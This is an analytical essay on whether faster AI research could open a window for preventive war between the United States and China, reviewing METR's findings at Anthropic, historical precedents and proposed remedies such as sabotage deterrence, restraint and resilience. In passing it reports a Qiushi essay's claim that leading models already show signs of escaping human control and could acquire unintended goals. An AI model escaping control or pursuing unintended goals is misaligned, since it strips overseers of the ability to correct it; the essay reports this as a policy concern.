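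The best public evidence on the pace of AI comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

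The exact speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's own AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The two results can both be true, because the companies may be at different stages, and METR relied heavily on how quickly test scores rose, while Google's finding concerns the whole research process.

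Models also improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. In November, METR published further tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. If progress in AI depends on choosing good research directions, this weakness could slow it.

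An "intelligence explosion" would require each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. A one-off increase in speed would not be enough. If one generation of AI took twelve months to build, the next would have to take less time, and the one after that less still.

| Time each new generation takes | Time to build ten generations |
|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before | About 3 years |
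| The same as the one before | 10 years |
| 10% more than the one before | About 16 years |

Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a recent doubling in speed suggests the time between improvements has been falling, but not that it will keep falling. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. The speed-up so far is evidence that a shortage of computing power isn't yet stopping extra research effort from helping, but he thinks it could become a problem later. Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year by a "naive extrapolation".

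There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that it will soon transform the balance of power between states, because that would also require one state to pull ahead of its rival and turn its lead into usable military strength.

### Whether a rival could see it coming

German planners could count Russia's railway lines and Japanese planners could count American warships, but a rival's progress in AI is harder to see because much of it lies in private code, data and computing clusters. The political scientist Sarah Kreps therefore argues in her chapter of the RAND collection, *Racing Toward Clarity*, that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments that can't tell what their rivals can do may assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962.

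She concludes that fast development could be safer than slow development, provided governments can follow each other's progress. They could do this by watching published test results, computing capacity and energy use. She also hopes AGI could help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions, which might prevent some crises from escalating.

Competition makes this kind of openness difficult. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As AI becomes more useful for AI research, companies will have more reason to keep such information secret. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, regards speed itself as a danger because, he says, companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

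Even people with inside access can disagree about how far a company's AI has advanced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which the company had not concluded at the time. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information.

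Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The evidence of late 2026 fits Brundage's forecast better. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be shorter than Kreps expected, but governments will have less time to arrange the openness her argument depends on.

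Uncertainty may not be the main danger, because a commitment problem can cause war even between governments that see the shift in power clearly. If the United States were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, seeing its progress more clearly could give China a stronger reason to act. Openness helps most if the shift is smaller than a rival fears, or if openness lets the two states check that both are keeping an agreement.

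Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI improved too quickly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. China would have both a reason and the time to act only if the change took somewhere between months and years. He thinks China could probably follow the technical work through espionage, but many influential people there doubt that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might underrate what its spies found.

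### Whether a lead would last

Thieves can copy a trained AI model, which is impossible with a railway or a battleship. Brundage writes that leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work. Even if the United States stays ahead, he expects other states to be close behind, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run the models.

AI companies' leads over one another have recently been short. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model a score of 53 in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of that class, from more than seven months earlier, scored 30. But Google had ample money and computing power, so its recovery does not show that a poorer competitor could catch up.

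Chinese companies have also stayed close to the leaders. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models tested by Artificial Analysis. Its maker published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run it. Zhou concludes that the gap between the United States and China is narrowing.

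Such rankings may understate the American lead because they leave out models that companies have not released. Computing power also matters, as Delaney points out, because a country that stole a leading model could still fall behind if it had too few chips to run many copies or train the next one. Zhou writes that the industry now sees electricity, rather than chips, as the main limit on growth. If so, American restrictions on chip exports would handicap China less.

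A lag that stays the same in months can mean a growing gap in ability. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and both countries double their pace of progress. If China stays six months behind, the gap grows from half a year of progress at the old pace to a full year. If only the United States doubles its pace, the gap reaches a year and a half of progress at the old pace after twelve months.

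How long the lead would last also affects which side feels pressure to act soon. If China expects to catch up soon, it has less reason to fight, just as Britain had less reason in the mid-1930s, when it expected to recover from Germany's head start. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. The United States would then be the side with a fading advantage. If the dominance doctrine is right and an early lead can only grow, China has more reason to hurry and the United States has less.

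### What the two governments seem to believe

American leaders often describe AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. These statements show that some Americans think the stakes are very high, but not that the government expects its lead to disappear soon, the belief that would give it a window.

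Trump has also begun to talk about limits on AI. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail. This talk of guardrails suggests concern about AI itself more than fear that China will overtake the United States.

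*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan 2026), published in November by *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, also warns of danger from AI itself. It says that leading models already show signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with unintended goals and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning eleven days later. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and notes that it does not call for slower development.

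A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to cooperate with its rival, but if it fears the rival's AI, it has a reason to act before it falls too far behind. The *Qiushi* essay comes closest to expressing fear of a rival's AI when it complains about repeated export controls by "individual countries", a phrase that clearly includes the United States. But it does not predict that American AI will leave China defenceless.

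Like the American oil embargo of 1941, the controls deliberately restrict something a rival needs. But Japan was using up a fixed stock of oil and could estimate when it would run out. China can still build chips, train models and gain time, and its published models suggest that the controls have not stopped its progress.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but have not generally accepted the idea of superintelligence. Chinese leaders could change their minds as AI improves. One researcher, Delaney, puts the chance at about 70 per cent that China will come to expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, but this forecast is not evidence that Chinese leaders believe it now.

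Public statements are a poor guide to such fears, because a government considering preventive action would have good reason to keep quiet. A change in policy would be better evidence. If Beijing saw a window, we would expect its officials to start arguing in private that time was running out, and those who foresaw the largest American lead to push for the toughest response. No public evidence yet shows that they are doing so.

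### Comparison with past windows

The table compares a possible AI window with four earlier cases. Several entries for AI are unknown because they depend on technology that does not exist yet.

| Feature | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | United States, 1945–49 | Recent nuclear programmes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the window | Germany, against Russia and France | Japan, against the United States | The United States, against the Soviet Union | The rival of the state seeking a bomb | China if America pulls ahead; America if China catches up |
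| Size | Large: generals doubted they could win by 1917 | Very large: Japan was losing its naval position and its oil | Large: the end of a monopoly, though the United States had few bombs | Large: the target would become much harder to attack | Unknown: from modest to decisive |
| Speed | About three years | Months to about three years | Four years, faster than many had expected | Years of work, then a sudden step | Unknown for state power; AI research is speeding up |
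| Visibility | Mostly good | Good for ships and oil | Poor | Mixed: inspectors and spies miss some sites | Mixed: rivals can test released models but not secret ones |
| Durability | Expected to last | Expected to last | Lasting, once the Soviet Union had the bomb | Usually lasting, once a state has a bomb | Unknown: rivals might copy a lead or never catch up |
| Beliefs | The army chief expected war; the chancellor grew gloomier | Most leaders thought time was against them | Officials overestimated the time left | Attackers feared a bomb, sometimes wrongly | Private beliefs unknown; no public sign that Beijing sees a closing window |

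Advanced AI most resembles a nuclear programme, because one technology might give a state a great deal more power. But a nuclear test is a clear event, while Delaney stresses that no single threshold separates a safe American lead from a dangerous one. The size of the gap matters more than when either country reaches superintelligence. German generals could point to 1917, and Japanese planners could estimate when their fuel would run out. An official arguing that this year was the last good chance to stop a rival's AI would have no comparable deadline.

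## Whether a state would strike over AI, and how to lower the risk

Without a clear deadline, a government that feared a rival's AI would have to rely on a forecast to decide whether to attack. In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to three AGI scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. If a preventive war did happen, they thought a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to start it than one trying to prevent a monopoly.

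The study uses four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to build it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

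Even a low probability of war can justify large precautions. A 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people amounts to 2 million expected deaths.

### Would a state fight to keep a monopoly?

A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can be much smaller than wars. The finding is plausible because a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack over a technology that nobody had built yet, while a state that already had AGI would know that it worked and might expect its AI to help the attack succeed.

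The United States did not go to war to preserve its atomic monopoly of 1945–49, partly because it had few bombs and expected the monopoly to last longer.

This is evidence that monopolists don't always attack, but it doesn't contradict Burdette and Demelash, who only compare two motives. The Soviet Union did not attack to prevent the American monopoly either, but spied on the American project and built its own bomb. Since neither motive led to an attack, the case can't show which is stronger.

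Israel's history fits their finding better. As the only nuclear-armed state in its region, Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, while Egypt never carried out its 1967 plans to stop Israel from gaining that monopoly. But China, unlike Israel's targets, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American monopoly is therefore the closer precedent for a contest between the United States and China, although an AI leader whose rival was only months behind would have much less time to decide than the United States had after 1945.

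### Why some writers expect a higher risk

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American race as a threat to its survival and would have a strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary. They add that a race would also make it more likely that people lose control of AI and that liberal democracy suffers.

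Their argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race but dismisses the risk of war. It is less useful for judging how large the risk is, because that depends on what China believes. An American official could think that superintelligence would be decisive but that China doesn't expect it to arrive. Delaney suggests that if Chinese doubts about today's language models persist while the models keep improving, China may be left working on other designs. But it would be dangerous for the United States to rely on these doubts, because China could change its mind at any time, and American leaders and companies keep telling the world how much is at stake.

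A rival's beliefs about AI companies matter too. American companies, rather than the government, are doing most of the work to develop powerful AI, but a rival may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that outplayed the best humans at Go, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

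### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing the danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. If every state expects this, none should try to get a monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

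The threat of sabotage, which could range from covert interference to physical damage, is meant to prevent any one state from becoming dominant. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other states.

The reasoning resembles Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible weapons programmes. It works only if a rival can see the project and would carry out the threat, and critics doubt that either condition holds for AI.

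Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied to the proposal in March 2025. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of a large attack is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for acting. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so states have a reason to hurry.

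They also feared that the threat itself would make war more likely, because each government would watch the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Suppose each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is making a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is then about 64 per cent. Most false alarms might not lead to an attack, but a policy of attacking in response to any apparent bid for dominance would make each one much more dangerous.

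Mazarr argues that the proposal also rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, which left neither with a good reason to strike first. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, both sides would always be preparing to strike first.

Even a successful attack might not delay a country's AI progress for long. If the country doubles its computing power every year, destroying half of it would set the country back one year, and destroying three-quarters would set it back two. The country could shorten the delay by giving its remaining computers to its leading AI project. It might also become more determined to build superintelligence, as Iraq seems to have become more determined to build a nuclear bomb after Israel's raid in 1981.

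Threats of smaller acts of sabotage are easier to believe, because a government could deny the acts and would risk less by ordering them. But such acts would probably do less damage, so the threats are less likely to deter a state that thinks superintelligence would secure its future. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory to model the contest between the United States and China. In its model, mutual sabotage is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its behaviour alone. This supports the prediction that rivals would sabotage each other, but both states could be better off if they agreed to stop.

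### A visible intelligence explosion

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that a state would launch a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. On this last point they cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

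They make an exception for a rival that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles, and they think a state might do the same over AI. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

This exception matters because their first reason for doubt is getting weaker. After METR's findings at Anthropic and the warning in *Qiushi*, leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction may not do so for much longer. The other reasons for doubt don't depend on scepticism about AI, so they would still apply.

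A state could also notice the explosion too late to strike. It would have to act after the evidence became convincing but before the rival's AI was strong enough to protect itself. If the explosion lasted three months, a government might spend most of that time checking its intelligence reports and arguing about what to do. Three years would give it time to attack, but also to improve its own AI or negotiate.

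*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of RAND's exercises on how American officials might react to sudden news about AI. The players learned of a Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months. They stressed the need to understand what was happening and to strengthen the government's ability to respond. This is only weak evidence of what a real government would do, because the players faced no real consequences. The exercise also provides little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to a similar American programme.

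AI could also increase the risk of war without being the main reason for fighting. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. States in such a crisis might also act too quickly because they feared a disarming strike, even if that fear was unjustified.

### What each remedy would change

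A hypothetical example shows what each proposed remedy would change. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a 70 per cent chance that it would then use this advantage to subjugate China. Suppose also that China counts subjugation as a loss of 100. If China waits, it faces a 56 per cent chance of that loss.

An attack on American AI has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, which China counts as a loss of 150. If it does not start one, it has a 50 per cent chance of failing, which would leave China in as much danger as before.

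| Remedy | What it changes | Average loss from waiting | Average loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 56 | 52 |
| Protection | The attack's chance of failing rises to 75% | 56 | 64 |
| Threats | The chance of nuclear war rises to 30% | 56 | 65 |
| Reassurance | The chance that America would subjugate China falls to 50% | 40 | 46 |
| A smaller shift in power | The chance of a decisive American advantage falls to 60% | 42 | 47 |

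Without any of the four changes, China does slightly better by attacking. Any one of them would make waiting the better choice. But if China thought that the United States would gain the advantage and would then abuse it, and was 95 per cent sure of each, no single change of the same size would be enough, so a government that frightened would need several kinds of reassurance and deterrence at once.

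### Protection and threats

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways to prevent an attack on AI into protection, threats and reassurance. Protection includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and computer systems, and spare facilities that can take over from damaged ones. It is meant to make a rival doubt that an attack would work. Its great advantage is that the rival doesn't have to trust anyone's promises.

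Protection is expensive, though, and the state has to pay for most of it in advance. Duplicate facilities and strict security would also slow AI development, so a government that badly wants to reach AGI first may be unwilling to accept them. Private companies own most American AI facilities and may resist the cost. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected.

Protection is less effective at deterring attacks when the attacker has little to lose by trying. If a covert attack would set a state back by 1 whether or not it worked, and success would be worth 100, the attack is worth trying even with a 2 per cent chance of success. Defences that would deter a missile strike might therefore not deter a covert attack by an intelligence agency.

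Threats of retaliation are meant to convince a potential attacker that it couldn't bear the consequences. They can cost less than protection because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. Both countries' nuclear weapons probably discourage large attacks, but a threat to use them in response to a small act of sabotage would be hard to believe. A victim that can't tell who was responsible may not be able to retaliate.

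A threat to retaliate against the attacker's own AI may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller notes that such a state might gladly accept damage to its weaker programme in return for damage to its rival's stronger one. A threat of worse punishment might deter it, but not if it expects to lose everything by waiting, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence overall. War is rare even though hostility between states is common, and he sees no reason for deterrence to fail more often over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He worries more about small attacks than about a deliberate great-power war, because leaders may think a small attack is safe and then lose control of what follows.

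### Promises of restraint

Reassurance is meant to reduce the fear that a stronger rival would abuse its power. Mueller's examples include joint AI projects, exchanges of technology, and openness about what each country is building. A state could also deliberately leave its AI facilities vulnerable, so that its rival could punish it for misusing them. But then it couldn't protect those facilities from attack, and concealing them would make openness harder.

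Patell and Guest study a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would reassure its adversaries by committing not to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. It could keep developing AI, but it would have to convince China that it would not use the resulting advantage for conquest. This is an attempt to solve the commitment problem Fearon described.

They identify two difficulties. First, the shift in power could make today's penalties for breaking a promise seem trivial. If the United States would lose 50 units of value in reputation by breaking the promise, but an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from a decisive advantage, that government could promise restraint now and break its word later. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so China could learn very little from it.

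The second difficulty is that a government's intentions can change. China might believe that the current American president is sincere but fear the next one, or fear that any leader with so much power would be tempted to use it. Public promises depend on somebody punishing the leader who breaks them. Voters might not do so if breaking the promise seemed to benefit them, and other states could do little to a country that had gained power over all of them.

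Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its adversaries' independence. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing the government's internal rules for using AI. Such a rule would reassure China only if China could check that American models followed it and that the government couldn't quietly remove it. Some of their stronger mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

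Restraint is easier if the rival is less certain of the danger. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one for conquest. In the example above, if China put the chance of an American advantage at 40 per cent instead of 80, its risk of subjugation would be only 28 per cent, and it would do better to wait even without promises. If China expected to catch up within a few years, American restraint would have to last only until then.

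Hendrycks and Adam Khoja take the opposite view, that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They are probably right that a promise alone can't be trusted, but Patell and Guest's argument doesn't require complete trust, only enough to keep the rival from deciding that war is safer.

Neither restraint nor peaceful American intentions would reassure a Chinese leader who feared that the United States might lose control of its AI. Both countries might want safeguards against this, but China would need evidence that the safeguards worked.

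### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for a world in which it does not control how fast AI develops or who leads. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They take inspiration from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

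A state that can survive its rival's new capabilities has less to fear from falling behind. Rideout is therefore meant to weaken the belief that a shift in power would leave the state defenceless, as well as the belief that an attack on its AI would succeed. It also requires less trust than restraint does.

But American resilience would calm American fears more than Chinese ones. If China is the declining state, peace depends partly on whether China thinks it can survive American AI. The United States would then have an interest in China keeping its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would be hard for an American president to defend in public. The strategy would also fail if AI produced new weapons faster than anyone could develop defences against them. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence gives some reason to think the most important defences already exist.

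Mazarr proposes a similar approach, which he calls "resilient equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country would face a single moment of overwhelming danger. This expectation could be wrong if the faster AI research for which METR has evidence turns out to be the start of an intelligence explosion. Heavy US investment meant to avoid falling behind could also look to China like an attempt to pull ahead.

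### Controlling the shift itself

An agreement to limit AI would address the shift in power directly, but compliance would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, point out that military and civilian AI are often almost identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look so closely that they might learn a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring different hardware. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets.

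This could help governments see which AI systems their rivals were using for war. It would help less with a civilian breakthrough that strengthened a whole economy and army, or with a company whose research suddenly accelerated.

Mueller also recommends changing what rivals believe about the shift. A government that is ahead should avoid exaggerating the military power AGI would bring, because the exaggeration may frighten its rival into attacking. But AI companies have good reason to make dramatic claims, which attract investors, and they influence public expectations much more than the government does.

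Honest warnings about AI could also make a strike more likely. Clark notes that this is a problem for people who work on AI policy, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for its dangers but may also be more willing to attack a rival that is close to building it.
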